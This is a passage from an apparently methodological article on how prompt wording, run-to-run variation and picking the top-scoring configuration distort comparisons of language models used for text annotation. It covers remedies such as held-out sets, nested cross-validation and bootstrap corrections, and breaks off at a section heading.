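Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, kept the formatting fixed and worded the same instructions in 20 different ways. Each prompt asked the model to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini scored between 54.6% and 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B between 39.2% and 75.6%. GPT-4o mini scored 14 points higher on average, but a researcher who gave each model a different one of these prompts could easily have found Llama ahead.

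In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered well-known tests with typos, extra quotation marks, paraphrases and similar changes that kept the correct answers the same. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two neighbouring models counts as a new ranking, so the figure sounds worse than it is. They also ran each test only once, so some of the swaps may come from chance variation between runs.

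### Studies that found small effects

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much each choice in a pipeline adds to the uncertainty of its result. In one test, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, a task much like annotation. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall safety rate, while the wording of the prompt made up less than 0.5%.

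The 0.5% covers only the shift that all the judges shared. Another 12.4% came from differences in how much the prompts moved each judge, and only these differences can reorder the models. Messing calculated both shares for an average over several prompts. With a single prompt, these differences would contribute several times as much, so the test is less reassuring about wording than the 0.5% suggests.

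Messing's second test used MMLU, the general knowledge test, without judges. Three models answered 200 questions with four prompts, and accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% between prompts. All the effects involving prompts made up 2.7% of the uncertainty, far less than the choice of questions did. With one prompt instead of four, they would make up about 10%.

### Why the findings differ

The measured effect of the prompt depends partly on how researchers score the output. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, but excluded that prompt because many of its answers ran on until they were cut off. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%.

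Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported by others. They ran seven models with 12 prompts on six tests. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, they first scored the open models by comparing the probabilities each gave to the answer options. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts. When another language model read the written answers and judged whether they were right, its standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

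The improvement was smaller on other tests. With the more flexible scoring, the rank correlation for the same four models was only 0.74 on OpenbookQA and 0.50 on GPQA, so rewording the prompt still changed their order. A judging model also needs its own prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge's sensitivity to that prompt has to be measured too. Annotation teams can mostly avoid the problem by restricting the model to a fixed list of labels.

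Work on annotation supports part of Hua and colleagues' argument. Barrie and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, repeat 12 classification tasks with many paraphrased prompts. Its labels for the issue survey respondents considered most important changed a lot with the wording, but became stable once the researchers removed answers in the wrong format. Removing such answers hardly helped on another task, predicting people's votes from profiles that left out their party and ideology. Those profiles gave the model too little information, so any change in wording could change its answer.

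Vague prompts can make accuracy more sensitive to the choice of prompt. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) used small open models to compare minimal prompts with clear ones that state the task and list the labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30 points across minimal prompts and by two or three across clear ones. The benefit was less consistent on text classification, where clear prompts sometimes did worse. Adding two worked examples per category to the prompt and using models trained to follow instructions removed most of the remaining sensitivity.

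Changes to the prompt affect newer models less, but can still lower their scores. For each model, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful paraphrase on each test and averaged the losses. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. With typos and similar damage to the words, they lost 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. A team that writes its prompt carefully mainly faces the risk from paraphrasing, unless the texts it wants to label are full of errors.

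An average score can also stay stable while individual labels change. Liu's second task was to rate political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness. GPT-4o mini's average closeness to the correct rating varied only from 0.755 to 0.770 across 20 prompts, and Liu concludes that rewording the prompt has little effect on tasks grounded in factual knowledge. But any two prompts gave the same rating to only 46% to 71% of the claims, depending on the pair. The score was stable partly because it gave credit for near misses and because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A researcher who only wants the average rating could ignore these changes, but they matter for compiling a list of false claims.

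On some tasks, neither the prompt nor the model makes much difference. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school maths lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, because the models made largely the same mistakes.

### Why labelling more items does not help

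Messing treats each result as a sum. It starts from an overall average and adds an amount for the item, the prompt and the model, an amount for each pairing of these, and some random noise. When two models label the same *n* items with the same *V* prompts, everything that affects both equally cancels out of the gap between them. What remains is roughly

variance of the gap = *D*/*n* + *G*/*V* + *R*/(*nV*)

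where *D* measures how much the gap varies from item to item, *G* how much it varies from prompt to prompt, and *R* covers the rest, including random variation between runs.

*G* is not divided by the number of items, because every item gets the same prompt. If a wording favours B by two points on average, it will do so whether there are 200 abstracts or 20,000, and only using more prompts can average this out.

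Suppose the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of two points across prompts, another invented figure. With 200 abstracts and one prompt, including this variation raises the standard error of the gap from 2.4 points to √(2.4² + 2²), or 3.1. With 20,000 abstracts and one prompt, the standard error only falls to 2.0. With 2,000 abstracts and five prompts, it falls to about 1.2.

A confidence interval that ignores variation between prompts can become less trustworthy as the sample grows. Messing had language models judge pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 100 pairs, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the target about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had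 narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

A team can ignore this uncertainty if it will label the whole collection with Prompt 1 exactly as tested. It then needs only the gap under Prompt 1, and the ordinary standard error is enough. If it may revise the prompt later, or wants to claim that A is the better model for the task, it has to allow for the other prompts it could have written.

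### Five models on 1,000 papers

Wei, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *LR-Robot*, report a comparison very similar to the one in the invented example. They labelled 1,000 finance papers by whether each develops or compares models for pricing options, a type of financial contract. Five language models labelled the same papers, using both a basic prompt and one with added rules listing kinds of paper that should get a "no", such as purely empirical studies. Each model ran three times with each prompt.

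| Model | Accuracy with rules | Accuracy without rules | Papers with the same label in all three runs (with rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.0% | 68.4% | 88.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 83.3% | 72.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 71.1% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.6% | 64.7% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 71.9% | 67.5% | 67.2% |

The rules raised accuracy by 11 points on average and changed the ranking. DeepSeek R1 gained almost 16 points and moved from third place to first, while DeepSeek 8B gained four and fell from fourth to last. Three of the ten pairs of models reversed order.

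With the rules in the prompt, R1 leads Gemini by only 0.8 points, which is probably within the margin of error even with 1,000 papers. Without the rules, Gemini leads by 4.4 points, which is too much to put down to chance, so the prompt did change how these two models compare. A team that picked Gemini without the rules and added them later would have ended up 0.8 points behind R1, while a team that picked R1 with the rules and later dropped them would have ended up 4.4 points behind Gemini.

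The rules also defined where the category ends, so the change went beyond rewording. The comparison is better evidence for finishing the codebook before ranking the models than for the claim that paraphrasing changes rankings. All five models are also now old.

### Running the same prompt again

Even at temperature zero, repeated runs of the same prompt often produce different labels. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. Providers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this as a primary cause of varying answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these tiny disturbances hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matter most between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline items are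 again the ones that change.

According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects it. That 2026 study searched ten medical notes for details that could identify patients, and ran its best methods five times each. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.002 for a single pass with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.018 for a multi-step pipeline built on Opus 4.8, though the extra steps probably contributed to the difference.

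Small differences can grow more in long answers. Messing cites *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) as reporting standard deviations of up to nine accuracy points at temperature zero. That study compared 12 hardware and software set-ups, and its tests included hard maths problems, where one different token early in the solution can change the rest of it.

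Short labels vary less from run to run. Reiter and colleagues ran every model and task design three times at temperature 1, where answers should vary more than at zero. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs and 0.76 between task designs. Rerunning moved the estimated share of offensive tweets by about 0.4 points, while changing the task design moved it by 5.6. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, with kappa between runs as low as 0.19 for some designs. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found a similar contrast when a language model graded other systems' work. The model's agreement with the reference varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, while small changes to the wording could move it by one to five points.

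The repeated runs on the finance papers show how much of a score's uncertainty comes from answers changing between runs and how much from the items. If a model gives one of two labels with probability *p*, the chance that three runs do not all agree is 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is three times the variance of a single answer. Gemini's labels disagreed on 5.3% of papers, so its variance between runs is 0.053/3, or 0.018. The total variance of a single result at 83.3% accuracy is 0.833 × 0.167, or 0.139. Variance between runs therefore makes up about 13% of the total for Gemini, 28% for DeepSeek R1 and 54% for the small DeepSeek 8B. For the two leading models, that share is smaller than in most of Wang's coding and maths tests.

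Answer noise matters more for the gap between two good models, because item difficulty largely cancels out and the noise does not. By the same calculation, running R1 and Gemini again on the same 1,000 papers would reverse R1's 0.8-point lead about one time in five.

### Consistency and accuracy

DeepSeek V3 was the most consistent of the five models, giving 97.8% of papers the same label in all three runs, but it ranked fourth in accuracy and mostly repeated the same mistakes. The labels from Reiter and colleagues' models also agreed with each other far more than with people's labels, with a median kappa of 0.54 against the human majority label. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking stability as a shortcut that needs no labelled data. This check can reveal a fragile pipeline, but reference labels are still needed to test whether a stable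 pipeline is accurate.

Wei and colleagues chose Gemini over R1 because it was nearly as accurate and 5.9 points more consistent. That makes sense if others need to reproduce the labels. But consistency is a weak reason to expect better labels, because average accuracy already includes every mistake that inconsistency causes. A majority vote over several runs may also improve an inconsistent model more than a consistent one.

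### Crossing models with prompts

A team can test how much its ranking depends on the prompt's wording by running every model with each of several prompts. This needs no extra human labels, since the team can score all the answers against the same reference labels. Five models, five prompts and 200 abstracts require 5,000 short requests.

Ideally, several people write one or two prompts each from the finished codebook, before any model labels the sample. Liu wrote all 20 prompts alone and warns that this may understate how much real researchers' wordings differ. Every prompt should contain the same definitions, list of labels and answer format, so that only the wording varies. The team can try each prompt on a few development items and fix any that produce unreadable answers before the comparison starts.

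One run per prompt is usually enough. In Messing's simulations on MMLU, asking each question three times with a single prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls to add questions first and then prompts. In the safety test, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five prompts with eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. If a model's answers might vary between runs as much as Llama 3.1 8B's, the team can check by repeating one prompt on 50 abstracts.

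To analyse the results, the team averages each model's score on each abstract over the prompts and applies the paired formula to those averages. It then adds the uncertainty from the prompts:

standard error = √(paired standard error² + *s*²/*V*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the gap across the *V* prompts. (This slightly overstates the error, because it counts some of the random noise twice.) In the invented table, A's lead is 2, 2 and −2 points, so the average is 0.7 and *s* is 2.3. If the paired standard error is still 2.4, the total comes to 2.7 points. With only three prompts, *s* is itself a rough estimate, so the individual gaps deserve a look as well.

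If one model leads with every prompt, the team has little reason to worry about the wording. If the leading model changes with the prompt, as it does here, the team can treat the two models as nearly tied, or tune a prompt for each on the development set and compare the tuned versions on the labelled sample. It should choose between these options before it sees the scores.

The team can also use all the prompts in the pipeline and take a majority vote, as the Karelian study did with seven. In Liu's question-sorting task, voting over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% compared with using one. Voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes with every wording, and it multiplies the cost of labelling the full collection.

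## How much does picking the top scorer inflate its score?

A team that has run five models with several prompts each will usually report the highest score. That score tends to be higher than the accuracy the winner will reach on the rest of the collection, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It arises because each score depends on both how good the model is and luck in which items were sampled, and picking the highest score favours those that benefited from luck.

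### Five equally good models

Suppose all five models in the invented example are truly 86% accurate. On 200 abstracts, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A model picked in advance would score 86% on average, but the best of the five would usually score more. The average excess is roughly

excess = *L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × √(1 − ρ)

where *p* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of items and ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. *L* is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for five draws.

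If the models' errors are independent, the top score will exceed 86% by 2.9 points on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average excess is 2.0 points, because an unusually easy sample then raises all the scores together rather than just one. In the invented data, A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.47, so 2.0 points is the more realistic figure.

Luck alone could therefore produce Model A's 88%. It could also explain the gap between A and E, which is exactly four points. With five equal models and a correlation of 0.5, the best and worst scores would differ by about four points on average. This doesn't prove that the models are equal, but a team that relied on the 88% might expect 1,200 wrong labels in a collection of 10,000 abstracts and get 1,400.

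The excess is smaller when one model is clearly better than the rest, because that model can score highest without luck. If one model were truly five points ahead of four others that were equally good, its winning score would be less than half a point too high on average. The excess is larger for noisier scores. The standard error of F1 in the invented example is more than twice that of accuracy, so the top scorer among five equal models would have an F1 four or five points too high.

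### Ten prompts per model

The winner's curse applies to configurations, so every extra prompt adds another chance of a score that is high by luck. With ten prompts for each of five models, the team is picking the best of 50 configurations. The table gives the average amount by which the top score exceeds the true accuracy if all the configurations are truly 86% accurate.

| Configurations compared on 200 items | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
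|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 5.5 points | 3.9 points |

Testing ten times as many configurations roughly doubles the excess. The last row is probably a little too high, because one model's answers to different prompts tend to share more errors than two models' answers do. If the correlation between errors were 0.8 within a model and 0.5 between models, the excess for 50 configurations would be about 3.4 points. Trying ten prompts on only one of the models would give that model a 1.7-point advantage from luck alone, which is another reason to tune them all equally.

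### Overstating the winner and choosing the wrong one

A team that chooses the top scorer may overestimate that model's accuracy, or may choose a model that is not the best. The accuracy lost through the second mistake is called regret. If all five models are equally good, the regret is zero whichever one the team picks, but the winner's score is still two points too high.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured both errors in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They ran an older seven-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which combined two temperatures, prompts with and without examples, and step-by-step reasoning on or off. Each configuration answered 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and its score on all of them served as its true accuracy. They then drew 20,000 small samples of these questions, picked the top scorer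 in each sample and compared its score with the true accuracies.

They tried two ways of using 64 questions to compare eight configurations. In the shared design, every configuration answered all 64 questions, and in the separate design, each answered its own set of eight. The table gives results in percentage points, with the excess measured from the best configuration's true accuracy.

| Test | Excess, 64 shared items | Regret, 64 shared items | Excess, 8 separate items each | Regret, 8 separate items each |
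|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 3.1 | 0.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

With shared items, the best reported score on MMLU-Pro was 3.1 points higher than the true accuracy of the best configuration. The winning configuration was on average 0.4 points less accurate than the best one, so its score overstated its accuracy by 3.5 points. On this test, the inflation in the score was much larger than the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong configuration.

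Sharing items greatly reduced the excess on all four tests, partly because each configuration answered eight times as many questions. It improved the choice itself less, since regret fell on the MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 tests but barely changed on the other two, where the configurations were either close together or easy to tell apart. A team with one labelled sample will normally run every model on all of it. The separate design is more like comparing scores from different publications, each with its own small test set.

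Viakhirev and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the average excess. If no two configurations' scores are negatively correlated, it cannot exceed

(*M* − 1)/*M* × √(sum of the squared standard errors)

where *M* is the number of configurations. For the invented example this comes to 4.4 points. The limit needs no assumption about bell curves or about how close the models are. It is cautious, though, and the excess in the study was usually much smaller.

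### Searching for a prompt on a small sample

Automatic prompt optimisers can make the problem worse by testing dozens of versions on the same items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small labelled set. Hu and Tang then checked the final instructions on 600 items the search had not used.

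The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 labelled items, depending on the task and model, and one to five points too high with 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions by topic, the score on the 16 items rose by 12.5 points during the search while accuracy on the 600 other items fell slightly. Most rewrites after the first round made the instructions worse, so many of the apparent improvements were worse instructions that scored well by chance.

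These were small models from 2024, but a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the same problem when it started from an instruction that was already good. With 16 items, its apparent gain on the bank questions was 14.1 points and its real gain was zero. With 256 items, the apparent gain was 3.3 points and the real gain was 1.8. With GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, the reported gain on the same task with 16 items was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

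### The MIT AI Incident Tracker pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study meant to check the tracker's model, Claude Sonnet 4, and look for a better one. The pilot is a useful example because the Initiative described each step, including those that can inflate a score.

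The team picked ten incidents. Seven covered the seven domains of the Initiative's risk taxonomy, and the other three were extra cases from the most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports and classified each incident in five ways:

- how severe the harm was, for ten types of harm
- its risk level under the EU's AI Act
- its cause, including whether the harm was intentional
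- its risk domain
- its subdomain, out of 24

The annotators worked from the same instructions as the models. Before they settled on consensus labels, their weighted kappa was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels.

Eight models then classified the ten incidents with the original prompt: four from Anthropic (Sonnet 4 itself, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview), Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. On subdomain, some models fell short of that level by about one incident. The models were clearly weakest on the AI Act, where half did worse than chance. Only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 equalled or beat Sonnet 4 on nearly every classification. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent, giving the same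 answer in repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5.

To fix the AI Act ratings, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially for ratings that disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together, on the same ten incidents. Opus 4.6 with the combined prompt scored highest, and it now matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five classifications.

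The Initiative does not make clear which models it tested with the revised prompts. It gives error figures for "all model and prompt combinations", which suggests that it tested several, but it shows scores with the combined prompt only for Opus 4.6. If only Opus 4.6 received the revised prompts, the team compared 14 configurations and did not test Kimi K2.5 with prompts that might have raised its score. If all eight models received them, the team compared 56 configurations.

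With only ten incidents, luck can raise the top score a lot even when there are few prompts to choose from. Suppose Opus 4.6's true accuracy on AI Act ratings was 60% with each of the seven prompts (the original and six revisions), and its errors had a correlation of 0.8 between prompts. The best prompt would then score about nine points too high on average, or nearly one incident in ten.

The true inflation may well be larger, because that calculation assumes that whoever wrote the prompts had not seen the incidents. Opus 4.6 wrote the clarifications after reading the mistakes on these ten, and a clarification can fix a mistake on one incident without helping on any other. Several models had misunderstood the risk levels, so a clearer definition ought to help on new incidents too, but we can't measure how much from scores on the same ten.

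The comparison with human reviewers also slightly favours the models, because it scores them against the consensus but scores each reviewer against the other. Suppose the reviewers agreed on six incidents out of ten and settled the other four by adopting one reviewer's label. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on eight incidents on average, so a model that matched it on six would equal the reported human baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

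The Initiative acknowledges most of these limits. It describes Opus 4.6's success as a result "on this pilot sample" and plans a study with more incidents. It also says that more reviewers per incident would make the consensus labels more reliable. Because it developed the prompt on these incidents, it plans to hold out a set of human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker as it changes. It intends to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and prompt, and its results favour Opus 4.6 as the model. Ten incidents are too few to support its conclusion that models are about as accurate as the human baseline, and the held-out incidents will be the first real test of that conclusion.

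### A held-out test set

The most reliable remedy is to score the winner on labelled items set aside for that purpose. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends splitting the labels three ways. The team writes and revises prompts on 10–20% of them, compares a fixed list of candidates on 40–60%, and scores only the winner on the remaining 20–30%. The team does not change the prompts after seeing the comparison.

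Having separate development and test sets does not prevent inflation if the team uses the test set to choose the model. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on labelling short texts from the language-learning app Duolingo by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The prompts were refined only on a development set, which kept them from fitting the test items, and the models were then scored on a held-out test set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on five of the nine labels, but anyone who chose it for that reason would still be reporting the best of four scores. With only four models, the inflation is probably small for common labels, but it could be larger for rare ones such as "elderly", which applied to 113 of the 3,000 texts in the two sets combined.

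A held-out set needs many labels to give a precise score. If the team in the invented example set aside 60 of its 200 abstracts, the winner's score on them would be right on average, but with a standard error of 4.5 points. The inflated score on all 200 would typically be off by about 2.9 points, including the two-point excess. A small held-out set therefore removes the upward bias but makes the typical error larger. It also leaves fewer items for choosing the model.

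A better plan is to choose the model on all 200 abstracts and then label new ones, drawn at random from the collection. Only the chosen model has to run on the new abstracts. At 86% accuracy, the team needs about 185 new labels for a margin of error of five points, and about 515 for a margin of three. Hu and Tang tested a smaller version of this plan on prompt searches that had used 16 items. Scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains.

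### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation gets more use out of the same labels by repeating the whole selection process. The team splits its 200 abstracts into five groups, picks the best configuration on four of them, and scores it on the fifth. It repeats this with each group left out in turn and averages the five scores. Each score comes from abstracts that had no part in that choice, so luck in choosing cannot raise it.

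*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) presents this as a workaround for small datasets, and cites Varma and Simon's 2006 finding that it gives an almost unbiased estimate. The method needs no extra labels. It takes a lot of computing for classifiers that learn from the labels, because every configuration must be retrained many times, but almost none for language models with fixed prompts, because the team already has every model's answer to every abstract and only has to redo the choice.

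The *Methodological Guide*, however, argues that nested cross-validation offers less for prompted models than for trained classifiers, because a prompted model doesn't change from one group to the next. That is right about training, but the winner's curse comes from choosing, and nested cross-validation still keeps the items used for choosing separate from those used for scoring.

The method has two more serious limits. The five rounds may pick different winners, so the average describes the team's way of choosing rather than the model it ends up with. Each round must also repeat every step that used the labels. If someone revised the prompt after reading mistakes on all 200 abstracts, they would have to rewrite it in each round without remembering the group left out.

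Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tried a similar method after searching for prompts for 11 older open-weight models. They split the test questions in half at random, chose the best prompt on one half, scored it on the other, and averaged the results of ten such splits. On maths and law questions, the best prompt's own score was on average 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this. (Zhang and colleagues report larger excesses, of 1.0 to 3.1 points, but they measure them from a reference that gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, so part of the excess may be real superiority.)

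Repeating the split matters because a single one can be misleading. For one model on maths, a single split gave 22.2% and the average of ten gave 26.2%, using the same prompts and questions.

Nested cross-validation can also be used to choose a model rather than to report its score. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues against that use in most practical cases. The winner's curse mainly distorts the reported score, and the ordinary comparison is often good enough for choosing a model.

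### Bootstrap corrections

The bootstrap can estimate the excess from the labels the team already has. *SOTA or Luck?*, a November 2026 study of public leaderboards, uses a version that draws fewer items than the sample contains. For 200 abstracts it works like this:

1. Draw 117 of the abstracts at random, with repeats, and find the model that scores highest on them.
2. Subtract that model's score on all 200 abstracts from its score on the draw.
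3. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(117/200), because scores vary more in small samples than in large ones.

The result is the estimated excess, which the team subtracts from the top score. The method uses smaller draws because the gaps between the models' scores may be due to luck. In a draw of 117, random variation can outweigh small gaps, so nearly tied models can change rank.

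In the invented example, if every pair of models had an error correlation of 0.5, the correction would be about 1.6 points, lowering A's score from 88% to 86.4%. A would come first in a little over half of the draws, and B in just under a fifth.

The same draws show how uncertain the rest of the ranking is. Each model's rank interval covers the places it took in the middle 80% of the draws. On the SWE-bench Verified coding test, the two tied leaders score 79.2%. The correction lowers that to 78.3%, and each leader's interval runs from first to sixth place. The study groups models into a tier when all their intervals share a place, and 13 of the 173 models fall into the top tier. With 95% intervals, the top tier grows to 24 models. The top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated excess.

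Across the 14 leaderboards, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points. The two largest corrections, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were on tests with only 50 tasks each. Halving the inflation generally takes about four times as many test items.

To check the method, the researchers randomly split each test's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked and corrected the models on one half, then compared the top score with the same model's score on the other half. The correction reduced the average error of the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It helps less with any single ranking because it doesn't remove random sampling error. In simulations with known true scores, it cut the average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error only fell from 1.97 to 1.55. It can also overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

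Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) introduced an older version that is easier to explain in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. It draws 200 abstracts at random from the 200 available, allowing repeats, and picks the model that scores highest on them. It then scores that model on the abstracts that were not drawn, usually about 74. The average of these scores over a few hundred draws is the corrected score. In their tests on trained classifiers, this method had similar bias to nested cross-validation and took far less computing. It also works for scores such as F1 that are calculated over a whole sample rather than for each abstract.

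| Remedy | Extra labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | About 185 for a margin of five points at 86% accuracy | Too noisy if it is small |
| Nested cross-validation | None | Must repeat every step that used the labels, including prompt revision |
| Bootstrap correction | None | Cannot undo the effect of prompts revised on the same items |

A team that fixed its list of models and prompts before scoring them can probably get a reasonable estimate from a bootstrap correction or nested cross-validation. A team that revised its prompts on the same items needs new labels. This applies to the MIT pilot, which also has too few incidents for resampling to help much.

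### Testing a successor on the old sample

After the team has chosen Model A, its maker may release a new version. The team can run the new version on the same 200 labelled abstracts and compare its answers with A's existing ones. This tends to be unfair to the new version, because A won partly by being lucky on these abstracts and its successor will usually share only some of that luck.

Suppose A is truly 86% accurate and its successor 87%. A's score on the old sample is 88%, two points too high. If the successor makes many of the same mistakes and its score on that sample is inflated by half as much on average, it will also score 88% on average, and its one-point improvement will not show up in the scores.

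Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured this effect with models fine-tuned for two tasks, inflecting words and sorting bank customers' questions. They chose the best of three models on 256 items, then trained it further to make a successor. The chosen models' scores on those items were 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average. The successors' scores were less inflated, so the same items understated their gains over the chosen models by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

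This bias has the advantage of making a worse model less likely to replace a good one. Chen and Li prove that a one-sided exact McNemar test on the old sample still has at most a 5% chance of approving a successor that is no better. When they tried it on bank questions, the test approved 22 of the 24 successors whose training was meant to improve them and none of the 24 whose training was meant to make them worse.

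Reusing the old sample also saves money. Chen and Li count the saving in model calls, since the old model has already labelled every item, but an annotation team also saves the cost of new human labels. In an earlier set of 112 successors, all real improvements, their method approved 88%. A test that used the same number of model calls on new items approved 77%, because those calls covered fewer items.

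The 5% guarantee holds only if nobody used the old sample to design the successor. A provider's new release normally meets that condition if the team's labels are private. The guarantee no longer holds if the team reads the new model's mistakes on those abstracts and then rewrites its prompt. Trying several successors and keeping the best one also brings back the winner's curse, which now favours the new models.

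The guarantee covers one update, so the risk of wrongly approving a release grows if the team uses the same 200 abstracts every time. The team can keep using the old sample to screen out clearly worse releases, and label new abstracts when it wants to measure the current model's accuracy or when a promising successor narrowly fails.

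## Which model should go into the pipeline?

Researchers usually want labels in order to answer a question, such as whether safety papers have become more common. The model with the most accurate labels does not always lead to the right answer, even when the team has compared the candidates fairly and corrected the winner's score.

### Accurate labels and wrong findings

Baumann and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from social science datasets and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then drew up 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

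One study tested every hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from each of 18 models. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, labels from GPT-4o, the best model, showed one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and showed one in the opposite direction 4% of the time. The average of the two failure rates, 26% and 36%, is an overall risk of 31%. For the smallest models, with about a billion parameters, the risk reached 50%, close to the 53% for labels assigned at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

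The 31% includes some trivial failures. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and a model's labels give 0.06, the model's conclusion counts as wrong, although the two results are almost the same. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels showed a false difference in close to 70% of cases. But the models also missed or reversed many clear differences. All 18 models are now old. Today's should do better, though perhaps not by much, since going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models only from 37% to 32%.

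High accuracy gave only weak protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 and still gave wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Its factors together explained 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, F1 accounted for 8% and the type of prompt (with or without examples, short or detailed) for about 0.1%. The prompt figure leaves out any benefit that comes through better labels, because the regression counts that under F1. It also compares broad types of prompt rather than individual wordings, so it does not contradict the evidence that rewording a prompt can change how models rank.

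Picking the model with the best score on a human-labelled subset lowered the risk by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o, but most of the risk remained. GPT-4o was itself the top scorer in 49% of cases.

### How uneven errors create a false difference

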